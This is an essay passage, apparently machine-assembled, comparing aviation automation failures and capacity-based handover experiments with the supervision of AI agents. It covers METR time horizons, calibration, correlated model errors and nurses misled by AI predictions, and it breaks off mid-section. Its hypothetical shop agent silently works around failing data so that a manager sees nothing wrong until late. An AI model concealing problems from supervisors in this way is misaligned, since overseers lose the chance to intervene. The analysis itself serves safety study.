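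Comparing different kinds of failure provides more useful evidence. For a thesis at MIT, Perez Gago (2025) analysed final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024 and judged whether pilots had responded appropriately to a system failure. Pilots responded appropriately more often in newer generations of aircraft. Their responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved since a study of the 1990s, but their responses to failures of the autopilot and related systems, and of instruments and navigation, were poor in both periods. Alert messages helped pilots with electrical and hydraulic failures but made no substantial difference with autopilot or instrument failures.

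This limits how much an added warning can help. Perez Gago suggests that pilots can see that a complex system has failed but struggle to understand what it will do next. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, therefore wants displays to go beyond an alarm and show the automation's goal, whether it is approaching a boundary and how to intervene. Engineers have also experimented with timing the handover according to how much capacity remains.

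Official investigations mostly cover serious events. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, studied less serious ones, using 496 reports that pilots sent to a NASA incident database between 2017 and 2024. The problems included aircraft at the wrong altitude, unstable approaches, terrain warnings and mistakes in programming the flight computer. The pilots evidently got through these events, so the reports include many near misses that accident files leave out. The reports can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur, because pilots choose whether to file, Hörhager selected reports that involved automation, and nobody counted the uneventful flights.

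### Woods's argument about AI agents

Woods used the eighteen cases to support a prediction about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He expects people to give these agents more authority as they become more capable, so their mistakes will have larger consequences. He also expects the agents to depend on one another, which allows one agent's error to hide or spread another's. People will then have to sort out the result while events move quickly. He says the current trajectory is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

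The argument relies on a warning about literal-minded machines, which Woods traces to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the actual world. When the two differ, an action that is correct according to the model may do harm. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) argues that this risk grows as people become able to deploy more autonomous systems.

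Automation can hide an approaching limit outside aviation too. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to keep customers' orders moving, and a supplier's stock figures become unreliable. The agent uses its own estimates instead, and when an estimate is wrong, it orders from a more expensive supplier. Parcels leave on time, so the manager sees nothing unusual. As on Flight 006, the results look fine while the means of achieving them are running out. When the other suppliers have no stock left either, the manager has to deal with wrong stock figures and hundreds of late orders.

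The human side of the comparison also seems sound. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a tendency to rely too much on automated systems, even when other information contradicts them. They note that as AI systems have spread, there have been more incidents in which the systems erred and their users failed to notice or correct the error.

An approaching limit may be harder to show for an AI agent than for the autopilot. The autopilot's limit was an angle, which a designer could have shown on a dial. An AI agent's limit is more often its competence envelope, which is as hard to detect as that of the power company's automated system. The shop's manager could count the remaining suppliers but would have no comparable figure for how far to trust the agent's estimates. Without such a figure, the manager could not use the simplest remedy from aviation, an alarm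 at 90 per cent of authority.

In other respects AI agents may do better than an autopilot. The autopilot on Flight 006 could not use the rudder, whereas an agent may find a different way to do a task. It can also ask for help or describe its workarounds in plain language, although the description is useful only if it is accurate. Many of an agent's tasks can also be paused, unlike a flight. The shop, for example, can hold its orders for an hour. A late handover is therefore most dangerous where an agent's actions are hard to pause or undo, such as payments or changes to a power grid.

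If the comparison with aviation holds, it should also apply to the benefits of automation. Flying became much safer during the decades when these failures occurred. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA expects advances in automation and AI to reduce risk further while adding new risks from complexity. But trained crews and independent investigators with access to flight recordings also contributed to aviation's safety record. Someone who supervises several AI agents between other tasks may have neither comparable training nor independent investigators to examine failures, so a company that adopts agents cannot assume it will get the same improvement.

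Woods does not predict how often agents will fail in this way, so his argument would fit either a few incidents or a few thousand. A company could find out more by making its agents log every workaround and how many alternatives they had left. Unlike accident reports, the log would include days when nothing went wrong, so the company could compare the workarounds that led to trouble with those that did not and see how much warning people had.

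## Flight-control experiments that measure remaining capacity

An *actuator* is a device that moves part of a machine, such as the hydraulic jack that tilts a control surface on an aircraft's tail. Every actuator has a physical limit, so engineers can calculate how much of its range is left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, build their definition of capacity for maneuver on this:

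c = 1 − |u|/u_max

Here u is the input to the actuator and u_max is the largest input it can carry out. When c is 0, the actuator is saturated. The same formula gives the percentages of authority left on Flight 006.

If u_max is 3 and the autopilot needs an input of 1.2 to hold the nose steady, c is 0.6. Damage that halves the effect of every movement raises the required input to 2.4 and lowers c to 0.2. The aircraft still flies level, but it has lost two-thirds of its remaining capacity. For an aircraft with several actuators, the measure is the value for the actuator closest to its limit.

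This is much narrower than Woods's concept because it leaves out the crew's skills, outside help and any control that the autopilot cannot move, such as the rudder on Flight 006. But a computer can read it many times a second, and it provides, for at least one kind of unit, the measure that the Fyra researchers found missing.

### Relaxing the goal to keep a reserve

A controller can protect some capacity by treating the last part of an actuator's range as a buffer. The parameter δ is the buffer's share of the range. With u_max at 3 and δ at 0.25, the buffer runs from 2.25 to 3. A second parameter, μ, determines how far into the buffer the controller goes. Let w be the input it would otherwise send, and L the lower edge of the buffer. When w is larger than L, the controller sends this instead (a rearranged form of the published rule):

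u = L + (w − L)/(1 + μ)

The rule divides the excess over the buffer's edge by 1 + μ. If a badly damaged aircraft calls for an input of 6, twice what the actuator can carry out, the results are:

| μ | Input sent | Input carried out | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.19 |

A small μ therefore doesn't guarantee a reserve. In this case the actuator saturates unless μ is above 4.

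Holding back also costs performance. The aircraft falls behind its target, and an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings in response to errors, would then demand even more from the actuator. Eraslan and colleagues prevent this by relaxing the target itself, which they call *graceful command degradation*, or GCD:

GCD = rms(x_m − r₀)/rms(r₀)

r₀ is the original command, and x_m is the behaviour the controller targets instead. Here, rms means root mean square, an average that gives large values more weight. If the pilot orders a climb of 100 metres and the controller targets 90, GCD is 0.1. Within the buffer, a higher μ keeps more capacity in reserve but also relaxes the goal further.

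An engineer can calculate both sides of this trade-off, unlike the one in Woods's theory. But in Woods's terms, the method is closer to graceful degradation than to graceful extensibility, because the designers decide in advance what the aircraft will give up and for what kind of damage. It supports extension only indirectly, by leaving some movement available for a later, unplanned event.

### When to hand control to a person

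In their first experiment, Eraslan and colleagues studied when an autopilot should hand over after a fault. Subjects sat at a laptop with a consumer joystick and tried to keep a blue sphere, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside an orange circle that moved up and down the screen. The autopilot flew first, and then a fault suddenly made the simulated aircraft sluggish. According to the paper's equations for the severe fault, a steady input now moved the nose only a fifth as fast, and after a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound signaled when the subject should take over.

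Fifteen people flew with the severe fault. The sound came immediately, late, or when a trigger based on c fired. The trigger fired when c's smoothed rate of change differed from its usual average by at least three standard deviations, which would be rare in ordinary flight.

| Handover signal | Delay of signal | Subject in control after | Tracking error | Capacity score | Jolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
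| At once | 0 s | 1.0 s | 354 | 6.80 | 82 |
| Capacity trigger | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 348 | 7.06 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 383 | 6.84 | 216 |
| None, autopilot alone | – | – | 478 | 8.92 | – |

The clearest result is that people flew the faulty aircraft better than this autopilot did. Even with a late handover, their tracking error was 20 per cent lower. Tracking was almost the same with an immediate signal as with the capacity trigger. The average errors differ by six, each with a standard error of about 15, and Eraslan and colleagues describe the difference as not significant. When they replaced the subjects with a mathematical model of a pilot, the two errors were 319 and 318. Late handover was worse than the capacity trigger by 35, which is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if the runs are treated as independent. The same people flew in every condition, so comparing each person's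 own runs could give a clearer answer.

The jolt scores look far more impressive, but their name is misleading because they are centered on the fault, and the handover may come several seconds later. Each score compares the tracking error in the ten seconds after the fault with the error in the ten seconds before it. In the late condition, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault, so much of the score of 216 may come from the autopilot's error rather than a jolt at the handover.

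That doesn't explain why the capacity trigger also did much better than an immediate signal, 26 against 82. Waiting a second may have helped subjects by letting the aircraft settle into its new behaviour. The difference may also have been luck. Eraslan and colleagues write that they randomised the time of the fault, but their timetable lists it at 50 seconds in all three conditions. If the circle was making the same movement at each fault, that movement may have favoured people who took over a second later. Testing more people on the same movement would not rule this out.

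The advantage did not reappear when three people flew with a fault that the researchers classed as mild. Their jolt scores were 209 for an immediate signal, 203 for the capacity trigger and 196 for a late signal. The capacity trigger gave the lowest tracking error, 217 against 236 and 259, but this is weak evidence given the standard errors of 14 to 21 and the few subjects. The paper also gives two different capacity scores for the triggered handovers. One, 7.79, is the highest of the three conditions, but the other, 7.61, is below the score for late handover.

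The experiment also did not test whether people can judge remaining capacity for themselves. The researchers calculated the trigger time from simulations, and the subjects only reacted to a sound, which took about a second. They knew a fault was coming and had no other work, whereas the captain of Flight 006 had no such warning and was busy with a failed engine. Most subjects were students, and the average age in the severe-fault group was 23, although one subject was an airline pilot with 2,600 hours of experience.

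### A trigger for sudden faults

In the abstract of the published article, Eraslan and colleagues describe a handover when capacity falls below a threshold, but the trigger they tested depends on how fast capacity is changing. This matters because in the kind of accident that motivated the work, capacity can fall too slowly to set off the trigger. On Flight 006, c for the control wheel fell from 0.69 to 0.13 between 10:12:30 and 10:13:10, or by about 0.014 a second. With the settings for the severe fault, and ignoring the smoothing, c would have to fall six times as fast, by about 0.086 a second, to set off the trigger.

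Engineers would choose different settings for a Boeing 747. Still, an alarm triggered only by how fast capacity falls is poorly suited to decompensation, in which capacity can fall slowly. A second alarm, triggered when c drops to a set level such as 0.2, would cover that case.

### Unused capacity that did not help

In the severe-fault experiment, the autopilot flying alone had the highest capacity score, 8.92, but also the largest tracking error. Its settings suited the aircraft before the fault and did not change afterwards. It had plenty of movement left but no effective way to use it. The fault was outside its competence envelope, which the capacity score does not measure.

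Remaining capacity is therefore informative only alongside performance. On Flight 006, the autopilot's compensation kept the error small while capacity ran out. The autopilot in the experiment responded badly, so the error was large even though capacity stayed high. A display that showed only c would have made this failing autopilot look like the safest pilot.

Averaging over time can also hide periods when no capacity remains. The capacity score starts from the root mean square of c over the run. An actuator that spends half its time at rest and half saturated gets a value of 0.71, while one that always works at half its limit gets 0.5. The first gets the higher value even though it has no capacity for half the flight. A pilot who needs to know whether the aircraft can survive another fault would learn more from the lowest value of c, or from how long c stayed near zero.

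The reported scores also do not match the printed formula. The formula divides the average of c by a desired reserve, δ × u_max, which is 0.75 with the values in the paper. Since c cannot exceed 1, no score can exceed 1.33, yet the table for the severe fault has scores from 6.80 to 8.92. Judging by the accompanying explanation, the researchers may have used the remaining input, u_max − |u|, instead of the remaining share. That would raise the highest possible score to 4, which is still below the scores in the table.

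An unstated scale factor might explain the gap. One of the paper's sets of tracking errors is multiplied by 10,000, and dividing the capacity scores by ten would bring them all below 1.33. If the same factor applies to every condition, it doesn't change the order of the conditions. But a score of 7.06 cannot mean that subjects had seven times the desired reserve.

### A pilot who supervises the autopilot

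*Resilient Flight Control* (Farjadian, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a different arrangement, in which the autopilot stays in control throughout. The pilot handles the slower tasks of noticing a fault, estimating how bad it is and deciding how far to relax the goal, while the autopilot makes the fast corrections. Woods, who originated the theory, co-wrote the paper, so this use of capacity for maneuver has his support. In a simulation of an F-16 fighter with damaged actuators, the design kept as much capacity as possible while relaxing the goal very little. However, the simulation assumed that the pilot would give suitable inputs, which real pilots may not do.

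Eraslan and colleagues put people in that role in their second experiment. Ten of the earlier subjects supervised a simulated F-16 and used the joystick's lever to set μ anywhere from 1 to 20. Unlike in the handover experiment, they could see graphs of remaining capacity, tracking and how far the goal had been relaxed. The first of two successive faults cut the actuators' effectiveness to 20 per cent of normal, and the second cut it to 15 per cent.

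| Control of the aircraft | Capacity score | GCD | Increase in altitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject sets μ, autopilot also gets a damage estimate | 1.21 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |
| Subject sets μ, no damage estimate | 1.16 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |
| Autopilot with μ fixed at 50 | 0.81 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive autopilot without a supervisor | 0.92 | – | 0.51 |
| Autopilot using optimal control | 0.84 | – | 160.8 |

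These capacity scores are all within the range that the printed formula allows. Relaxing the goal further does not necessarily leave more capacity. The autopilot with μ fixed at 50 relaxed its goal almost 14 times as much as the supervised one but ended up with less capacity, because it failed to cope with the second fault.

The supervised autopilot did much better than the alternatives, but human judgement may have had little to do with this. The subjects could tell from colours and sounds how severe each fault was. During training, the researchers had told them the best μ for each severity and shown them that those values stopped working when two faults combined. The computer supplied the damage estimate, with an error of 0.2, which is at least as large as the effectiveness that remained. For the row without an estimate, the researchers reran the flights on a computer with the subjects'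 settings of μ.

The supervisors would have faced a harder comparison if the researchers had included an automatic rule that looked up μ from the severity signal, or a fixed μ within the range that subjects could use. The researchers did demonstrate a fixed μ of 1, which let the actuators saturate many times, but values such as 10 might have done well. The experiment supports adjusting μ to the damage, but it doesn't show whether a person needs to do the adjusting.

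The book chapter *Safe shared control between pilots and autopilots in the face of anomalies* (Eraslan, Yıldız and Annaswamy, 2023) again presents both arrangements with human subjects in simulated flights. It appears to use the same experiments, so it should not count as a replication. Eraslan and colleagues call their original results a first step and recommend larger studies in realistic simulators, with pilots of varying experience.

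*Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya, 2026) extends the method to an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or batteries to the electricity grid. In the simulation, the inverter's limit is 0.7 and δ is 0.15. The inverter loses half its capacity, then a further quarter, and then demand rises. The operator sets μ to 1.2 after the first loss and 10 after the second. The voltage stays within its permitted range, while under a conventional fault-tolerant controller it drops below 90 per cent of normal.

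Dehghani and colleagues also derive how large μ must be to prevent saturation:

μ ≥ (w − u_max)/(δ × u_max)

By this rule, a μ of 1.2 is enough when demand on the inverter is at most about 0.83, and a μ of 10 is enough for demand up to 1.75. The researchers show that a poor estimate of the damage raises the μ needed to guarantee safety, so an operator who misjudges the damage has to give up more performance. No person took part, and the researchers chose the operator's settings themselves. Their printed formula for reserve capacity also seems to be upside down, because it divides the desired reserve by the remaining reserve, which makes the score rise as the inverter gets closer to its limit.

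### Looking for a limit in an AI component

An AI agent can have limits that resemble an actuator's, such as a budget, a maximum number of steps or a limit on how much text it can process at once. If an agent may take 200 steps and has used 150, c is 0.25, and a supervisor could set an alarm for when c gets too low. But an agent can also fail with most of its steps unused. For open-ended work, u_max would have to represent the hardest or strangest task the agent can do well, and u would have to measure the current task on the same scale.

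*Physical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in the physical world, offers one candidate for the limit. It defines a system's *capability boundary* as the limit of the conditions under which the system meets a set standard, with computing resources, human help and safety constraints held fixed. Holding these fixed is sensible, because an agent that succeeds only after a hint from a person has not shown a wider competence envelope of its own. However, the boundary has many dimensions, so using a single number for u_max would lose information. For example, a household robot might cope with dim light or wet floors alone, but not both together.

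*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* comes closer to the flight measure. Its researchers tested ten agents on 400 simulated household tasks, with the severity of stress λ on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ* stands for the highest stress an agent can tolerate, one could define remaining capacity as

c = 1 − λ/λ*

If λ* is 0.8 and the current stress λ is 0.6, c is 0.25. Experimenters set λ in a simulator, but c is difficult to calculate in somebody's kitchen, where nobody knows the value of λ.

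The test can also pass an agent that misses the safety threshold. It compares progress, safety violations and three other results with their thresholds, then averages the worst few ratios. If it averages the worst two, and an agent reaches 0.8 times what the safety threshold requires and 1.3 times what the other threshold requires, the average is 1.05 and the agent passes. The aircraft measure uses the actuator closest to its limit, which is safer when one failure is enough to cause harm.

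The same tests include a more practical signal, recovery cost, which measures the extra planning, movement and risk it takes an agent to get back on course after a disturbance. Two agents completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3 and 55.8 per cent, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Among tasks that ended successfully, physical disturbances raised the average cost from 11.6 to 36.3. As with the turning control wheel on Flight 006, effort rose while the result stayed acceptable. A supervisor could monitor recovery cost without knowing the agent's limit, but would need to know how much effort each kind of task normally takes. Establishing that is feasible for clearing a table but much harder for a research project nobody has attempted before.

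*Resilience Quantification and its Support for Operational Resilience* (2026) proposes a different measure, the volume of the set of all degradations from which a system can recover without losing functionality. For a factory with two machines, engineers could map which combinations of wear still leave production on target. They could not do the same for an agent that answers customers' letters, because nobody can list every way a letter might be unusual.

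*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of metrics, includes the "adaptability delta", an agent's performance after seeing a few worked examples minus its performance without them. An agent that improves from 60 to 75 per cent scores 15 points, while one that improves from 95 to 97 scores two, despite being better at the task. The metric shows how much examples help, which may be useful when an agent meets an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show how close the agent is to failing at its current one.

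None of these proposals measures in real time how close an agent is to the edge of its competence envelope in open-ended work. A company could still test any candidate measure, including an AI system's own confidence, by recording it on thousands of tasks and checking whether failures are more common when the measured remaining capacity is low. Suppose the insurance company finds that its AI system reliably handles claims with up to 12 documents, and sets u_max to 12. A claim with nine documents then has a c of 0.25. But the system will still fail on a claim with two documents, where c is 0.83, if one of them is an invoice in a format it cannot read.

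## Tests of AI systems at their limits and in teams

Researchers can find an AI agent's limit without a gauge of its remaining capacity by giving it longer and longer tasks and recording where it starts to fail. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, does this with major AI releases. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes.

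### A limit that moves

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyse METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Engineers attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and experts supplied a time for the 29 per cent that had too few valid attempts. METR's original formula for an agent's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

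ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 55 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 20. These give a β of about 0.95, so the odds fall by about 60 per cent each time the task length doubles. By this formula, the model would complete 28 per cent of tasks that take a person 110 minutes and 99 per cent of those that take about two minutes.

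*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out the gap between the two horizons. A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If the risk were the same in every minute, the success rate would halve with each additional 55 minutes, and the 80 per cent horizon would be 18 minutes, close to the 20 that METR measured. This gradual decline is compatible with brittleness because it is an average over many tasks. On any one of them, the agent may do well up to the moment it fails completely.

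The limit has risen quickly from one model to the next. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

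The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler on the forum LessWrong, varies several assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

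Developers produced this growth by training new models, so it mainly shows that a developer and its models can extend their range together. The theory also concerns whether an agent can extend itself during a task, and there is a good case that current agents do. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Agents adapt to mistakes and use tools while they work, and METR counts a run as a success even if the agent had to recover from its own error along the way. A software job that takes a person 12 hours is likely to include obstacles the instructions don't mention. An agent that abandons a failed approach, writes itself a new tool and finishes the job has done much of what Woods means by extension. Woods credited earlier automation with little or no such capacity, but that judgement is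 out of date for software work.

Reasoning before each step seems to help AI models. In experiments cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, models without a reasoning stage made more errors at each step once they had already made some. Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed relatively accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. Self-correction is less dependable. When researchers asked models to reconsider their answers, the models sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. An agent benefits most from rechecking its work when external evidence, such as a failed software test, indicates that the first attempt was wrong.

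An agent's range also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived images poorly. A model that could work for hours on code managed only about two minutes of making coffee in a real kitchen. METR's next large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found continued exponential improvement in some abilities, with weaker results where success depends on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A company can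 therefore learn little from an agent's record on one kind of work about how it will handle another.

Sometimes an agent is capable of a task but works from outdated information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. To test whether agents would discover the recovery, the researchers set the first two rounds in advance and let the remaining 12 agents choose in the third.

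The agents ran on small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with little or no extended reasoning. When they had only the basic instructions, or those plus a reminder of rules already in them, the agents never tried server A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that the server could recover, without giving the time or telling agents to try it. This made almost no difference when the status report was brief. When the report also gave a separate time for each server's reading, along with some other details, 58 per cent of the OpenAI agents and 99 per cent of the Anthropic agents tried server A. In a further test, the separate times alone produced most of this effect.

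Getting stuck in outdated behaviour is one of Woods's three patterns of breakdown, and in this experiment it depended on what people had told the agents. The models could explore, but did so only after being told that the world might have changed since the last report. The experiment does not show how larger models that reason at length would behave with the basic instructions.

### Knowing when to ask for help

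Time-horizon tests record whether an agent completed a task, but not whether it expected to. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same score as one that confidently submits a wrong answer, although the first is much better for neighbouring units in the network.

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its results, so that answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough for a system to determine when to ask for help. Suppose the insurance company's AI system settles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. If it reports 90 per cent confidence in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which claims to check. With the same accuracy, it could instead report 99 per cent confidence in 800 claims and 54 per cent in the other 200. If it is calibrated at both levels, the 200 claims contain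 92 of the 100 errors, so its neighbours can tell which claims to check.

Engineers already build systems in which one AI model can hand a question to another. In a *cascade*, a cheap model tries each question first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model when confidence is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that a cascade does no better than choosing between the models at random if its confidence check cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen also cites earlier work showing that a rule based only on the first model's confidence can be a poor one, because it ignores the second model's errors, and passing on a question achieves little if the second model would get it wrong too.

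Chen also tested whether a program could predict from a question alone which of 15 models would answer it correctly. On a mixture of familiar benchmarks, always using the best model gave 92.3 per cent accuracy, and a perfect choice for each question would have given 96.7. A simple program captured about 9 per cent of the possible improvement on new questions, with a margin of error that included zero. The two more sophisticated programs did worse than always using the best model. In the fourth attempt, a language model received each question with a summary of every model's strengths and picked the same model every time.

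These programs had to decide before anybody had attempted the question. A model that has started work may have better evidence, such as a calculation that does not add up or code that will not run. The failure to predict success from the question therefore does not show that models can't recognise trouble during the work. METR's tasks would be a good way to test this. Researchers could ask each agent for its chance of success at the start and again halfway through, then check whether the runs that later failed had lower figures. They could also see how early the figures began to fall, which determines how much warning a neighbour would get.

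### Nurses with good and bad advice

If a machine gives no sign that it is wrong, the person working with it has to notice the error. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested whether people do so in an experiment published in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases in a remote monitoring exercise and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rater would be more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about the others.

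All participants saw vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition they had no help from AI. In a second, an AI system displayed the predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care. In a third, it marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition, and in a fourth it did both. The cases were historical, so the researchers knew each patient's outcome and could include predictions that were accurate, mediocre or badly wrong.

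*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants told emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. As a hypothetical example, if unaided nurses rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 60 per cent improvement would widen the three-point gap to 4.8. A 100 per cent decline would close the gap, and a 120 per cent decline would leave the nurses slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

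Nurses working without the algorithm easily handled some of the cases on which it did badly, but they mishandled such cases when they saw its misleading predictions. If they had used the predictions only where these were better than their own judgement, the nurses and the algorithm together could have covered more cases than either alone. In the theory's terms, the algorithm was a neighbour that reduced the nurses' capacity while doing the job its designers gave it.

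Marking the relevant data did not prevent this, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. The result counts against this kind of explanation but does not rule out others, such as a statement that the algorithm has seen few patients of this type. The timing of the prediction may also matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

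Average results would hide the danger. If the system gave its best advice in nine cases out of ten and its worst in the tenth, nurses would still perform about 43 per cent better on average than without AI, using the middle of each reported range. Misleading cases would have to make up more than a third of the total before the average fell below that of unaided nurses. A hospital could therefore buy the system because of its average results and be unprepared for unusual patients. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers propose that hospitals should, at a minimum, test people and AI together and include cases where the AI does badly.

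The experiment is large for this field; the same laboratory's studies usually have 20 to 30 participants. But nearly all the participants were students, and they recorded a level of concern instead of treating anybody. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience and say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from the AI's mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle that point. Woods helped to run the experiment, so it is not an independent test of his theory. It also had no growing queue of patients, so it did not test saturation. It shows what bad advice can do to people with capacity to spare, and a nurse with 20 patients waiting might check the advice even less.

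### Models that fail on the same cases

One model can catch another's mistakes only to the extent that the two fail on different cases, which is also the condition under which neighbours in a network can help one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

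Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder for a company to get both quality and variety, since the best models are also the most alike in their errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none, because the models tended to rank the same applicants low.

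*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all cases in which at least one is wrong. It uses this measure because it reflects both how often the models fail together and how often they give the same answer when they do. The second rate alone can be the same for pairs that fail together at different rates. For example, two models that each fail on 10 per cent of questions might both fail on 1 per cent or on 10 per cent, and in either case agree on 60 per cent of their joint failures.

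A company that uses three or more models can still misjudge how often they all fail together, even with good data on every pair. For example, three models might face four equally common kinds of question. In one arrangement, all three models get the first kind right, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In another, each model alone fails on one kind, and all three fail on the fourth. In both arrangements, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But some model is always right in the first arrangement, while all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions in the second.

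Chen calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong β (unrelated to the β in METR's formula). If a system can only choose among its models' answers, whether by vote, cascade or any other rule, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems in a mathematics test, or 5.2 per cent. For programming tasks, the share that every model failed was 7.9 per cent. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only 2.3 per cent for the mathematics test. The mathematics result depends on a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a company that used pairwise correlations to estimate how well using several models protects it would probably overestimate that protection.

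Voting can also waste a group's knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

Combining models helps in some kinds of work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models made software more reliable, though by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The benefit depended mainly on which models the researchers combined. A company most wants a second opinion on edge cases, the unusual inputs at the limits of what a program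 should handle, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures overlapped most on these inputs.

None of these studies measures how often people fail on the same cases as models. The unaided nurses did well on some cases that the algorithm got wrong, so a person may add more variety than a second model does. To preserve that variety, a hospital could ask nurses for their own rating before showing them the algorithm's prediction.

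### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can perform badly even when every member is competent and has time to spare. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent wrote the program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

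The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to meet the detection target would cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient, and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

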